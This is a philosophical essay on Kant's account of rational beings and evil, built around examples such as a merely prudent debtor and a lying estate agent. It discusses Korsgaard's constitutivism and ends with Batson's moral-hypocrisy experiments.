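A being can rank self-love above the moral law only if it recognizes the law and feels some pull from it. Kant thinks every human being does both. But he also considers rational beings that could never want to break the law, a reasoner that has never thought of it, and a being that would break it out of sheer opposition. He contrasts these beings with humans, and the contrasts help show how much of his account follows from reason alone.

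A holy will has no incentive that could compete with the moral law, so nothing commands it and it feels no respect for the law. A perfect record would not make a human being holy. A judge who refused every bribe for forty years would still have had to refuse them, and could have taken the money each time. Kant denies that being unable to do wrong makes a holy being less free. In a note added to the second edition of the *Religion*, he says that God's freedom consists in "absolute spontaneity", not in being equally able to do good and evil. Absolute spontaneity means that nothing earlier in time determines what God does (6:50n).

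### A reasoner who never suspects that there is a law

Kant introduces the merely prudent reasoner in a footnote to his list of the three predispositions to good (6:26n). There he explains why he counts the predisposition to personality separately from the predisposition to humanity, which already involves reasoning and comparing.

Kant writes that a being may have reason and yet be unable to choose a maxim merely because it could be a universal law. Even the most rational mortal being might still need incentives that come from objects of desire. It might reason perfectly about what would satisfy its desires most fully, and how to get it, without ever suspecting that an absolutely binding moral law could exist. If the law were not "given us from within", no amount of reasoning would let us invent it or win our will over to it.

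Suppose such a being, Clara, owes a friend 500 euros, and the friend has no proof of the loan. Clara would like to spend the money on a trip, which is worth 500 euros to her. If she doesn't repay, she will lose the friend, whose company she values at 300 euros. There is also a one in ten chance that the friend will talk and cost her 1,000 euros in business, an expected loss of 100 euros. She expects to gain 500 euros and lose 400, so she books the trip. If she valued the friend's company at 450 euros, she would repay.

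A human debtor also thinks that he owes the money, and this doesn't depend on any of the figures. That thought never occurs to Clara, and better calculation wouldn't give it to her. A cleverer Clara would estimate the risk of gossip more accurately, but she would still be making the same calculation.

The note covers two cases. In the first, Kant allows that a being might see which of its maxims could be universal laws and still not be moved by this, much as someone can notice that a house number is prime without wanting to do anything about it. In the second, the most rational being has never thought to ask which ones could be. Clara could presumably learn about morality from other people, and might even pass an exam in ethics. But Kant's remark about winning over the will suggests that this knowledge wouldn't be enough to move her. She would use what people call wrong to predict how they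 are likely to react.

Clara would not be evil either, though her friend would still lose 500 euros. Kant ends the note by saying that we learn only through the moral law that we are free from the control of our other incentives and accountable for what we do. A being for whom the law was no incentive would lack goodness without opposing it, like a magpie that carries off a ring.

Kant qualifies his claim with the words "at least, not so far as we can see". He says only that we can't rule out beings like Clara just by thinking about what reason is, not that they exist or even that they really could.

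### Rational beings and moral beings

Kant marks this difference with two terms in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:418). A *vernünftiges Wesen* is a being that has reason. A *Vernunftwesen* is a being of reason in a stronger sense, because its inner freedom makes it capable of having obligations. Kant says that reason, as a capacity for knowledge, might belong to a merely living, bodily being, and could guide that being's actions without its having any obligations. Human beings are rational in both senses, while Clara is rational only in the weaker one.

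Rueger (2020), in *Kant on Feelings, Sensations and the Gap Between Rationality and Morality*, finds the same difference behind an odd argument in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790). Kant supposes there that pleasure is a sensation separate from its cause. The pleasure of a good dinner and the pleasure of having told the truth would then be the same thing with different causes, and the only question would be how to get the most of it. People could accuse one another of foolishness, Kant says, but never of wickedness, because they would all have the same goal (5:206). In Rueger's terms, we would be rational beings but not moral ones, and we could neither help being hedonists nor be blamed for it.

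Rueger argues that Kant avoids this conclusion by treating pleasure as an attitude to something rather than as a separable sensation, so that pleasure in honesty is not interchangeable with pleasure in dinner. If this is right, whether a being is like Clara depends on how it feels as well as how it reasons. A being whose satisfactions were all of one kind could count even the satisfaction of doing right only as one more quantity to add up. Rueger connects the argument with the importance Kant gave to moral feeling and its cultivation from 1788 onwards.

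### The nation of devils

In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant claims that even "a nation of devils" could solve the problem of setting up a state, as long as they had understanding (8:366). These devils are purely self-interested reasoners. They all need general laws to survive, but each is secretly inclined to exempt himself. They have to design a constitution under which their selfish aims check each other, so that they behave in public as if they had no such aims.

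Ten farmers who share an irrigation canal might face this kind of problem. Each could gain 100 euros by taking extra water at night. If an inspector catches one theft in four, any fine above 400 euros makes stealing unprofitable on average. The inspector would take bribes, so the farmers let him keep the fines, and nobody can then bribe him for less than the fine. That gives him a reason to invent thefts, so they also need a court. With these arrangements the canal works well, although no one involved is honest.

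This solution depends on Kant's assumptions that the devils need the laws and that each is weak enough for the others to punish. A farmer who owned the spring, or who could fight off the other nine, would have no reason to pay the fine. Kant was gloomier in his 1784 essay on history, where he wrote that human beings need a master to make them obey the law, but that the master would be another human being who needed one too, so no perfect solution is possible (8:23). In 1795 he promises only good behaviour in public, and the farmers would presumably go back to stealing water if there were no inspector to catch them.

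In *Kant on the Limits of Human Evil*, Formosa describes these devils as rational amoralists. They can see which maxims could be laws for everyone, but they ask what they would gain by following them. He thinks they have the predisposition to personality, because without it they could not be responsible for anything, but have failed to develop it. This makes them different from Clara. They know that they are making exceptions for themselves, and Kant calls their dispositions evil. Bruno, who gives his customers full measure only when it pays, closely resembles them.

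### Does every rational will stand under the law?

Clara is hard to reconcile with the third part of the *Groundwork*, where Kant argues roughly as follows (4:446–448).

1. A being with reason and a will has to regard itself as the author of the principles it acts on. It can therefore act only under the idea that it is free.
2. A being that can act only under this idea really is free, as far as its conduct is concerned.
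3. A free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing.
4. So the moral law holds for every being with reason and a will.

Kant insists that morality must hold for every rational being. He says it would not be enough to show from supposed experiences of human nature that human beings are free, because morality is a law for us only as rational beings. So if Clara has a will, the law binds her even though she has never suspected it.

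Some interpreters have concluded that Kant made a mistake in the note. *Reconsidering RGV, AA 06:26n and the meaning of ‘Humanity’* (2013; RGV is the standard abbreviation for the *Religion*) sets out an argument of this kind from Allen Wood. To rank her goals, Clara must judge some of them better than others, which requires standards of value. If Kant is right that morality is the foundation of all such standards, she must be able to recognize morality and respond to it after all.

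Clara may not need standards of value. She may put the trip above the friendship just because she wants it more, and ranking things by how much she wants them doesn't require any idea of what is worth having. Wood could reply that she then isn't judging anything to be better, and so isn't really setting herself goals.

The 2013 article defends the note with something like this reply. It argues that Kant uses "humanity" in different senses. In the *Groundwork* and the *Metaphysics of Morals*, the word covers the power to set ends, but in the *Religion* it covers only a kind of practical reason that is "subservient to other incentives" (6:28). On this reading, Clara's desires fix her ends and her reason only finds the means. She has no will in Kant's sense, so the argument of the *Groundwork* doesn't apply to her. The note is then a warning about the limits of our knowledge. Logic alone can't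 rule out that we are like Clara, although it would be irrational to believe this, because we have to think of ourselves as free.

This reading explains why Kant writes "so far as we can see". It also fits his wording, in which the sum of the being's incentives determines its end. But, surprisingly, it implies that the most rational being in the world might have no will. Someone could fairly object that Clara plans a trip, considers its cost and would give it up if it were too expensive, and that this is what it means to set an end.

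Formosa rejects the idea of a purely instrumental reasoner. He argues that the same faculty produces advice such as "save now if you want to be comfortable later" and commands such as "do not lie". A being that couldn't formulate the commands couldn't formulate the advice either, and so couldn't act rationally. If so, Clara couldn't even plan her trip. But in the note Kant seems to say that she could, and the argument proves less than Formosa needs. Two abilities can depend on the same faculty without everyone who has one having the other, just as some people can sing but not whistle, though both use the breath.

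On a common reading, Kant had given up trying to derive the moral law from the idea of a rational will well before he wrote the note. In the second *Critique* (*Kritik der praktischen Vernunft*, 1788), he describes our consciousness of the law as a "fact of reason" (5:31), which we can't derive from anything more basic. He also writes there that if pure reason really is practical, it proves its reality through what it does, and all clever argument against the possibility is useless. In the note, Kant adds that clever argument would be equally useless for giving the law to a being that lacked it. The two works agree on this, so any change of mind came in 1788, not 1793.

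If we know the moral law only as a fact, we need to ask which beings it applies to. Gomes and Stephenson take up this question in *On the Practical Necessity of the Categories* because they want to know whether all finite thinkers must share our most basic concepts, such as cause. They argue that if the moral law binds all finite thinkers, then all of them must share these concepts. Their reason is that beings under the law are free, free beings must have the concept of freedom, and freedom is a kind of causality.

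Gomes and Stephenson argue that human consciousness of the law might tell us about other rational beings too, because we are finite rational beings as well as human beings, and we might be aware of the law as either. They think a comparison with space and time gives a better reason for doubt than the mere fact that this consciousness is human. According to Kant, we perceive everything in space and time, but we can't know whether other finite thinkers do. He says that the moral law, too, is "given" to us (5:47), so perhaps we can't know how far it extends. At 5:31 he says that pure reason gives the law "to the human being", but at 5:16 he says that proving freedom of the human will would prove it for all rational beings. Gomes and Stephenson conclude that the case for limiting the law to human beings has yet to be made.

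They also distinguish theoretical grounds for a belief, which are evidence that it is true, from practical grounds, which come from our having to decide what to do. Kant can't have thought that we know on theoretical grounds that the law binds every finite rational being, because it would follow that we know on theoretical grounds that we are free, which he denies.

Their distinction suggests a way to reconcile the texts that requires Kant to give up less than the others do. His remark in the note that, so far as we can see, a being might reason and yet lack the law is about theoretical insight. We can accept it along with his claim in the *Groundwork* that we must "lend" the idea of freedom to every rational being with a will (4:448), which is about how we have to think of such a being for practical purposes. But as Gomes and Stephenson point out, having to lend a being this idea doesn't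 mean that the being uses it. If a stranger reasoned as well as we do, we might have to treat her as someone under the law and still be unable to tell whether she was another Clara.

Merritt offers a different explanation of why the texts seem to conflict. She argues that in his earlier works on ethics, Kant starts from rational agency as such and brings in facts about human beings only after establishing that the law is binding. The *Religion* is about "the human being" throughout, and starts from the idea that human nature includes everything people need to make themselves good. Kant says that the predispositions belong necessarily to the possibility of human nature (6:28), but not that they belong to every being that can reason.

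### The being that would oppose the law itself

Clara is indifferent to the moral law, whereas a devilish being in Kant's sense would care a great deal about the law because it would want to defy it. Kant denies that any human is devilish in this sense.

Kant considers the devilish being while looking for the source of human evil (6:35). He asks whether reason could be so corrupt that the moral law no longer had authority over it. His objection relies on the argument from the *Groundwork* that a free will can't be lawless and that only the moral law can be its law. A free being exempt from the moral law would therefore be a cause that worked without any law, which is a contradiction.

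Kant argues that appetites alone would explain too little about human evil, since a creature with only appetites would be an animal. An evil reason would explain too much. Nobody can act without an incentive, so a being with such a reason would have to take opposition to the law as its incentive, which would make it devilish. Kant denies that humans are like this. Even the most wicked person, he says, does not reject the law "in the manner of a rebel" (6:36) or adopt evil because it is evil (6:37).

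The contradiction rules out a free being over whom the law has no authority, but it doesn't obviously rule out one that accepts the law's authority and hates it. Kant discusses someone like this in a footnote to the *Metaphysics of Morals*, where he tries to explain why the formal execution of a king fills people with horror (6:320–322n). An ordinary criminal makes an exception to a law he otherwise accepts. We can also imagine a criminal who makes it his rule to act against the law, although he can't rationally deny that the law is valid. Kant says that, as far as we can see, human beings are incapable of such pointless wickedness, but that a system of morals should still include the idea of it.

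Formosa connects this idea with Kant's lectures on ethics, where the devil is a being that does only evil, "without struggle or inducement". Kant treats this devil as an unattainable extreme, opposite the angel. Human beings fall between the two because they always have, at least potentially, something to overcome. A good person may have to resist greed or fear, and a villain may have to resist pity, fear of prison, or his own judgement that he is doing wrong. According to Formosa, a devil of this kind is thinkable, though no human happens to be one. By contrast, a free being with a corrupt lawgiving reason is impossible.

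The devil of the Bible also appears in the *Religion* (6:43–44). In Kant's reading of Genesis, evil begins in a spirit with a higher destiny than ours, and human beings fall because this spirit leads them astray. People can plead that their appetites tempted them, which leaves some hope that they will improve, but the spirit has no such excuse. Kant asks how the spirit became evil, and thinks the Bible leaves this unanswered because nobody can understand where evil first came from. His own account of evil would do little to explain the spirit's, because a being with no needs has no innocent self-love to put above the moral law.

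### Cruelty for its own sake

Many readers have thought the twentieth century proved Kant wrong about human beings. The American philosopher John Silber wrote that people's power to reject the moral law in defiance is an ineradicable fact of experience, and that Kant's ethics is inadequate for understanding Auschwitz.

The political theorist Hannah Arendt had a slightly different complaint. In *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951), she credited Kant with suspecting that radical evil existed, but thought he had immediately explained it away as a "perverted ill will" with motives anyone could understand. In her view, greed, resentment and the desire for power could not account for the death camps. She later attended the trial of Adolf Eichmann, was struck by how little he seemed to have thought about what he was doing, and came to believe that evil can be extreme but is never radical. Her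 later view doesn't help Silber, since a man who hardly thinks about what he is doing isn't defying anything.

Claudia Card's less grand example is the "badass", which Timmons reports she takes from Jack Katz, who studied the attractions of crime. Badasses seem to do evil for evil's sake. They are familiar from crime fiction, though some are based on real people. One might beat up a stranger in a bar, refuse the wallet the stranger offers, and make sure the stranger knows there was no reason for the beating.

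Kant's examples of human evil include killings from which "not a soul reaps the smallest benefit" (6:33). He took them from European travellers' reports, which are poor evidence about the peoples they describe, but his use of them shows what he thought his theory could cover. In a note, he says that victors who boast of their massacres take satisfaction only in their own superiority and the destruction they can cause. He counts this as human evil, not devilish evil. The man in the bar also gets something out of the beating if he enjoys feeling powerful.

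Formosa makes the difference more exact. A sadist who hurts people for pleasure, or a racist who does so for an ideology, does not choose evil as evil. To do that, he would have to choose an act simply because he was conscious that the moral law forbids it. A vandal who smashes a shop window because he likes the noise would be just as pleased to learn that the owner had wanted it broken, while a devilish vandal would be disappointed. Kant's critics have a point, because some human vandals would be disappointed too.

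Henry Allison replies to Silber that Kant's denial that humans can be devilish concerns what a being must be like to be morally accountable at all, and is not a psychological claim based on observing people. If a person did not recognize the law's authority, we could not hold them responsible for breaking it, so calling the organizers of Auschwitz devilish in this sense would excuse them. On this view, no crime could refute Kant, just as no heroic rescue could prove that someone had a holy will.

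Allison's reply works well against the idea of a person whose reason has lost the law, but less well against the idea of one who recognizes the law and breaks it out of spite, because that person would still be accountable. Richard Bernstein objected in 2002 that people do not choose freely unless they can choose to be devilish. Kant can answer that freedom doesn't require every incentive to be available, since God is free and cannot do evil. People choose which of their incentives to act on, but not which incentives human nature gives them. Kant still has to explain why spite towards the law isn't one of those incentives, and his list of predispositions to good leaves it out without explanation.

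Formosa thinks that a Kantian can admit spite of this kind. Kant must hold that recognizing a duty always attracts people somewhat, but he can accept that it sometimes also repels them. The law humiliates their self-conceit, and humiliation can cause resentment as well as respect. A man whose wife tells him that he ought to apologize to a neighbour he has insulted may see that she is right, be furious about it, and insult the neighbour again for that reason. Formosa allows that people can in this way do evil because it is evil, without having a devil's character. He thinks such cases are marginal, and that human passions explain the worst crimes better.

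*Like devils, but still humans* examines six forms of devilish or nearly devilish evil in Kant's texts and concludes that the worst evil he considers possible in human beings is evil done to assert oneself. The article also doubts that anyone could clearly separate this from evil done for its own sake. The man in the bar, for example, may hit the stranger because hitting him is wrong, or to show that rules about right and wrong don't apply to a man like him, and he probably couldn't say which. If he wants to show that he is above the rules, he fits Kant's description of self-conceit, which is self-love that sets itself up as a law.

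### The inhabitants of other planets

Kant used rational beings other than humans to make philosophical points, but he also took their existence seriously. *Kant's wager* (Losch, 2016) describes him as firmly convinced that other worlds are inhabited. In the *Critique of Pure Reason*, Kant says he would bet everything he owned that at least one of the planets we can see has inhabitants (A825/B853).

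As a young man, Kant speculated freely about the characters of the inhabitants of other planets. The third part of his *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755) assumes that minds depend on the material of their bodies. He thought that human beings consist of coarse, sluggish material, which causes error and vice by making clear thinking tiring and letting the passions dominate. He believed that planets further from the sun consist of lighter material, and inferred that their inhabitants think faster and more clearly. Borrowing a joke from Alexander Pope, he suggested that some of them would admire Isaac Newton the way we admire a clever ape.

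Kant expected these beings to be morally better as well. He wrote that insight, when it is clear enough, becomes more attractive than anything the senses offer and can keep the senses under control. He then asked whether there is sin on other planets, and suggested that the capacity to sin may require a "middle position between wisdom and irrationality". The inhabitants of the outer planets might be too wise to sin, and those nearest the sun might be too dull to be responsible for what they do. That would leave the Earth, and perhaps Mars, in the dangerous middle. He admitted that none of this could be proved, and left the question to people more comfortable with such speculation.

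Kant was still imagining life on other planets in his *Anthropology* (1798), but the beings he describes there are no wiser than we are. They cannot think without speaking their thoughts aloud (7:332). Kant doubts that they could live together in peace unless they were all as pure as angels. He uses the example to show how much human beings conceal, and how easily concealment turns into deception and lying. Such beings would be much easier to govern than the nation of devils, in which everyone cheats in secret.

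By then Kant no longer believed that coarse matter makes people bad. If it did, nobody would be to blame for being bad, and he says in the *Religion* that moral evil cannot come from "mere limitations in our nature" (6:43). Livelier minds might make fewer mistakes about what to do, or about how to get what they want. But Kant now understood evil as ranking two incentives that people already have in the wrong order, which they can do without making any mistake of that kind. As long as the wise inhabitants of Saturn had needs of their own, they would experience the moral law as a command, and they could understand it perfectly and still rank it second.

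## What would close the gap: more insight, more rationality or a change of heart

If a perfect understanding of the moral law isn't enough to make a being put it first, it isn't obvious what would be. Suppose Marta, who buys and sells flats for a living, is selling one whose cellar floods every few winters. A buyer asks whether it has ever flooded. Telling the truth would lower the price by 20,000 euros, so she says no, even though she knows she ought not to lie. A friend who wanted to reform her might try to teach her more about right and wrong, help her become more rational, or hope for a change of heart.

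Kant thinks only a change of heart would close the gap. He writes in the first preface to the *Religion* that people who need some incentive besides the law to do their duty have themselves to blame, and that nothing outside them can relieve this need (6:3).

### More insight

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly does wrong. He thinks people who say that pleasure overcame them have measured badly. Pleasures close at hand look bigger than distant ones, just as nearby objects do, and an art of measurement would correct the illusion. On this view, Marta sees the 20,000 euros clearly but underestimates how much the lie will harm her. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates says that doing wrong damages the wrongdoer's soul, a harm she could easily overlook.

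Kant gives Socrates a smaller task in the *Groundwork*, where he says that a philosopher can, as Socrates did, make ordinary people attend to a principle they already use without teaching them anything new (4:404). One reviewer complained that the book contained no new principle of morality, only a new formula. Kant replied by asking who would claim to have invented morality, as if no one had known about duty before (5:8n). Since he thinks even the worst villain recognizes the law's authority, he would not expect Marta's problem to be ignorance.

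Socrates and Kant also have different kinds of knowledge in mind. Socrates means knowledge of what is good for the person who acts, while Kant separates a person's well-being from moral good (5:59–60). For Kant, Marta may have measured her own interests perfectly. If Socrates convinced her that lying would damage her soul, and she told the truth only to avoid the damage, she would be better informed but still putting herself first.

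A follower of Socrates could answer that Marta doesn't really know that lying is wrong, because if she did, she wouldn't lie. But this makes being moved to act on it part of what "know" means, so no amount of teaching is sure to give her the knowledge. She could still lack it even if she could explain to trainee estate agents exactly why sellers shouldn't lie.

Insight can still do some good. Kant grants that innocence is easily led astray, and that philosophy can help people hold on to what they know (4:404–405). A good argument might take away Marta's excuse that all sellers lie and all buyers allow for it. But, like Bruno, she can use the same intelligence that lets her follow the argument to find a better excuse, or a more careful answer for the buyer, such as that the cellar has been dry for two years.

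### More rationality

Perhaps Marta knows enough but isn't rational enough. In *Skepticism about practical reason*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1986) answers an argument she finds in Hume and Bernard Williams, that pure reason can't be the foundation of morality because it can't motivate anyone. She separates doubts about whether pure reason tells us what to do from doubts about whether it can move us to do it, and argues that the second have no basis unless the first are correct.

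Her argument starts from a form of internalism, on which something can be a reason for action only if it can motivate people insofar as they are rational. But people aren't always rational, since rage, grief or illness can prevent them from responding to reasons. So a consideration that leaves someone unmoved may still be a reason for that person.

A man may want to keep his teeth, be able to afford a dentist and have a free afternoon, yet not go. According to Hume, he must not really want to keep his teeth, or must want something else more. Korsgaard thinks he may be what she calls truly irrational, recognizing a reason but failing to respond to it. If people can fail this way when only their own interests are at stake, they can also fail to respond to moral reasons. Williams held that a reason has to connect with something already among a person's motives. Korsgaard replies that every rational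 being's motives may include the capacity to be moved by pure reason.

If reason requires Marta to tell the truth, and "more rational" means more responsive to reasons, then a more rational Marta would be honest. A being that responded perfectly to reasons would have what Kant calls a holy will. But we can't infer from this what a cleverer Marta would do. Korsgaard herself imagines a being that could work out the means to its ends without being motivated to take them. If that being reasoned better, it would find better means but still not take them.

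Paul Russell, in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, objects that Korsgaard explains why reasons sometimes fail to move people, citing causes such as grief or rage, but not how reasons move people when they succeed. In those cases, she says only that the person is rational. He compares this to explaining fire. If something flammable doesn't catch light, we can look for an interfering cause such as damp, but we still need to explain how flames make anything burn. Korsgaard points out that nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain why rational people believe the conclusions of sound arguments. Russell answers that beliefs, unlike reasons for action, don't have to set a body in motion.

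His objection doesn't refute Korsgaard's main point, since a reason can apply to someone it doesn't move. But it shows why greater rationality is hard to use as a cure. When we call an honest seller rational, we describe what Marta lacks, but we still don't know how to give it to her. Kant couldn't tell us either, because he thought nobody could explain how reason moves people.

Korsgaard's examples also fit Kant's account of evil badly, because grief and illness happen to people. If something similar had blocked Marta's reason, she would resemble the wrongdoer in Schmid's theory, who deserves no blame because an obstacle got in the way. On Kant's account, there was no such obstacle, and Marta chose to put the price of the flat first.

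### Whether being an agent commits anyone to morality

In later work, including *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Korsgaard tries to derive morality from what it takes to act at all, a strategy philosophers call constitutivism.

1. To act is to make something happen oneself.
2. An action must therefore be effective, so anyone who wills an end must also will the means to it.
3. The effect must also be the agent's own. She must act on a principle that she herself regards as a law for her conduct, because otherwise something else would be acting through her.
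4. The principles she ought to regard as laws for herself are those she would regard as laws for anyone in her circumstances. This makes them moral laws.

Korsgaard says that Kant still needed to prove the fourth step. She also says that he never held this view, and cites his note about the reasoner who is an expert on means and never suspects that a moral law exists. She thinks Kant was wrong to believe that advice about means gets its force from desire. A man who would like to be fit, but hasn't made fitness his aim, isn't irrational if he stays on the sofa. He is irrational only if he wills the end and ignores the means, and this rule holds for everyone, whatever they want.

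Bad actions are still possible on this view, because an attempt to act can fall short of the standards for action and still count as an action, just as a blunt knife is still a knife. But Korsgaard adds that nobody can fully choose a principle that puts self-love above morality, so outside influences must partly explain the choice. This again makes Marta less responsible for her lie than she is on Kant's view.

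David Enoch objected in 2006 that what we ought to do can't follow from what action is. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, explains the objection with a chess example. The aim of checkmate determines which move is correct, but if the building is about to collapse, the player should leave. The aim matters to her only if she has a reason to be playing. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", who is very like an agent but lacks the feature that is supposed to commit agents to morality. The shmagent can ask why it should be an agent instead. If Enoch is right, the most Korsgaard can tell Marta is that she has a reason not to lie if she has a reason to be an agent.

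Korsgaard replies that people have no choice about being agents, because even choosing not to act is something they do. Silverstein thinks this proves too little. He points out that people stop being agents whenever they fall asleep. They may have to act in order to stop being agents, but that doesn't make agency inescapable, just as his office isn't a prison because he has to do something in it to leave. Enoch adds that even if people can't help doing something, it doesn't follow that they should do it.

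J. David Velleman and Luca Ferrero have a better reply. A woman can stop playing chess and then consider whether to start again, but she can't stop being an agent and then consider whether to resume, because only agents can weigh reasons. Silverstein builds on this by asking who is raising the question. An agent can sensibly ask whether to go on being one, as a soldier does when he considers throwing himself on a grenade, but the standards that govern his other actions also govern this one. A being that isn't an agent can't have reasons to act, so the question has an answer for anyone for whom it makes sense.

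Evan Tiffany suspects constitutivists use "agent" in two senses. On his reading, people can't escape agency in the thin sense of acting for reasons, but morality follows only from a much richer kind of agency, which they may be able to do without. In *New Shmagency Worries*, Leffler (2019) objects that Tiffany assumes what he needs to prove, because constitutivists deny that any thinner kind of agency is relevant. But Leffler also argues that a sophisticated enough shmagent could have practical reasons without being an agent as constitutivists define it, so the problem returns.

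Tiffany's suspicion seems justified if someone like Clara, the merely prudent debtor, could exist. If planning her trip is enough to make her an agent, then being an agent doesn't commit her to morality. If it isn't enough, constitutivists may be right that agents are committed to morality, but Clara will still keep her friend's money and book her trip.

Marta, by contrast, already accepts that she ought to tell the truth. A successful constitutivist argument would show that she can't disown this requirement, but she wasn't trying to. She could agree with everything Korsgaard says, admit that her lie was a defective action, and still keep the 20,000 euros.

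The word "rational" covers both skill in reasoning and a willingness to let reason decide one's aims. Skill includes foreseeing consequences, noticing contradictions and working out which maxims could be laws for everyone. A person can become more skilled without becoming more willing, just as a company can hire better lawyers without becoming more law-abiding. Its directors will get sounder advice, but they still decide whether to follow it, and if they want to evade the law, better lawyers can help them do so.

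### A change of heart

According to Kant, Marta needs to put the moral law above her other incentives. She doesn't need a new incentive, because she has never lost her respect for the law. He says that if people could lose that respect, they could never get it back (6:46).

Kant distinguishes a change of heart from merely behaving better. A drinker may give up drink for the sake of his health, and a liar may become honest for the sake of his reputation (6:47). Such people improve gradually, through practice, without a change of heart. If a neighbour told the buyer about the flooding and Marta lost the sale, she might become scrupulously honest within a few years, but her maxim would still be to tell the truth when it benefits her.

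A person can't reverse her basic maxim gradually, because Kant holds that she must rank either the law or self-love above the other. He therefore says that she becomes good through a "revolution" in her way of thinking, a kind of rebirth that takes a single, unchangeable decision (6:47–48). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, resolving to try harder next time isn't enough, because the disposition behind the resolution stays corrupt.

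The revolution doesn't make anyone's conduct perfect. The next 20,000 euros would still tempt Marta, and it might take her years to stop shading the truth. Kant thinks God could see her new maxim and all her later progress as a whole, and so would already count her as good. Human beings would see only slow improvement. People usually start with their conduct instead, he says, fighting their vices one at a time and leaving the root untouched (6:48).

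Kant thinks moral education can help. He says even children can detect the slightest trace of a selfish motive, so teachers should let them examine the conduct of good people (6:48). Suppose a class hears about a seller who admitted that her cellar flooded, then learns that the buyer had already ordered a survey. The pupils will admire her less, because she may have expected the survey to reveal the flooding. If they can find no selfish motive, their respect for what she did will grow. But Kant warns teachers not to present good deeds as marvels, because pupils might conclude that doing one's duty is extraordinary (6:48–49).

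Kant thinks people do much to corrupt one another, so he concludes in Part Three of the *Religion* that they need to help one another by forming an ethical community. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards this as a special kind of duty that human beings have collectively, to work together for the highest good. He expects the community to take the form of a universal church. A state can force people to obey its laws, but nobody can force them to obey from a good motive, so membership has to be voluntary (6:95–96).

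If every seller in town were open about damp cellars, Marta would find it easier to be open too. But her honesty would then be weaker evidence of a change of heart, because she would have less to lose by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that members of the community must already have undergone the revolution. If so, the community can protect people from relapsing, but it can't bring about their first change of heart.

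### Whether a corrupt will can repair itself

Kant admits that he can't explain how a person could make herself good, and asks how a bad tree could bear good fruit (6:44–45). If Marta's basic maxim is to put herself first, then any decision to reform would seem to rest on that maxim and be another way of looking after herself. Kant likewise says that human beings can't root out the propensity to evil, because only good maxims could do it and the ground of all their maxims is corrupt. In the same sentence, he says it must be possible to overcome evil, because human beings act freely (6:37).

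Kant argues that we must be able to become better, because the moral law commands us to and it can't command what we are unable to do (6:45, 6:50). He adds that it is just as hard to understand how a being with a good predisposition became evil as how an evil one could become good, and he thinks the fall into evil has actually happened.

Kant's argument depends on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which has apparent exceptions. A man who has gambled away the 500 euros he owes a friend ought to repay the money, even if he can't. Kant could reply that the man's duty now is to do whatever he can towards repaying it. But a critic could likewise say that Marta's duty is only to struggle towards a good heart she may never attain.

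The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who think Kant's position is incoherent. Gordon Michalson argued in 1990 that Kant "wobbles" between Christian and Enlightenment commitments. The free will that has to carry out the repair is itself what needs repairing. Nicholas Wolterstorff thinks Kant contradicts himself by accepting Augustine's view that fallen people can't recover without God's grace while also insisting that people's moral worth depends entirely on themselves. Lawrence Pasternack replies that Kant examines Christian doctrines to see which fit a religion based on reason, rather than simply adopting them.

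Pasternack seems to be right about Augustine. In Kant's account, evil hasn't damaged anyone's ability to choose the good. Marta still knows through reason that she shouldn't lie, she still feels respect for the law, and she freely chose to put herself first. Michalson's worry remains in a weaker form, because Kant can't say what would lead her to choose differently. His only answer is that he can't explain her original choice of evil either. This is a fair reply to someone who calls the change impossible, but it gives Marta's friend little idea of how to help.

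A revolution also has a before and an after, which is a problem if people choose their basic maxim outside time. Kant concedes that we can't conceive of the change as an event in time, where earlier events would make it necessary, but he denies that the change is therefore impossible (6:50).

Kant allows that God may have to help people become good, but he holds that they must first do everything they can to become better. He thinks that someone who relies on grace expects to become good by doing nothing, and that people readily claim to be naturally incapable of reform because it is hard work (6:51–53). Andrew Chignell, who largely accepts the critics' objection, concludes that people can at most hope for divine help.

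### How anyone could tell

Suppose that over the next ten years Marta sells thirty flats and tells every buyer about the damp. Kant says that she still can't be certain of a change of heart, either by looking inward or by reviewing how she has lived, because "the deeps of the heart" are inscrutable to her (6:51). She may have put the moral law first, or become rich enough not to need the money. Feeling sincere doesn't settle the matter, since people are most easily deceived about whatever improves their opinion of themselves (6:68).

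Kant thinks that someone whose conduct has improved steadily over a long period may conjecture that her disposition has improved too, and reasonably hope to keep improving (6:68). He doesn't think certainty would do her any good (6:71), presumably because if she were sure her heart was good, she would stop watching over it.

Other people know even less. Suppose a licensing board that once banned Marta from selling property has to decide whether to readmit her. The board would learn most from sales in which she could have lied safely and profitably. Even a perfect record in such sales would leave open whether a larger sum would tempt her, as it did with Anna. The board can reasonably decide that buyers will be safe with her, but it can't establish that she is good in Kant's sense.

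A bad record isn't conclusive either, since the board can't observe Marta's maxims. If she lied to a buyer again, it might be because she never changed, or because she changed but hadn't yet overcome an old habit.

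## Evidence that knowing and doing come apart, in people and in AI models

Like Marta's licensing board, researchers who study moral conduct can't see anyone's maxims. They can give people a chance to profit from doing wrong and ask them what they think is right, but their experiments can show only how often people depart from the standards they profess.

### The coin and the mirror

In a series of experiments, the American psychologist Daniel Batson presented people with a small temptation. Each participant had to assign two tasks, one to herself and one to someone she would never meet. One task was dull, and the other earned a raffle ticket for a 30-dollar prize. She decided alone, and the other person would never learn that she had made the choice.

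*In a Very Different Voice* (Batson, 1997) reports three small studies with 80 female undergraduates in all. When nobody mentioned morality, 16 of 20 gave themselves the better task, though only one said afterwards that this was moral. In the next study, the experimenters suggested flipping a coin. Ten of 20 participants did, and nine of those ten got the better task. With a fair coin, the chance of at least nine in ten getting it is about 1 in 93.

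*Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons* (Sie, 2015) reports that people who took the better task after flipping the coin rated the morality of doing so at 7.11 on average, on a scale from 1 to 9, while those who took it without flipping gave an average rating of 3.56.

Batson, Thompson and colleagues (1999), in *Moral Hypocrisy*, asked how people manage this. They first labelled the coin so that nobody could misread the result, but the outcomes were no fairer. Then they put a mirror in the room, which earlier research had found reduced cheating, and the unfairness disappeared among those who flipped the coin.

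The mirror taught these participants nothing new about fairness, so they apparently already had the standard and could act on it, which fits Kant's view. But the experiment doesn't show why the mirror worked. It may have made people attend to what they owed the other person, or made it harder to cheat and still think well of themselves.

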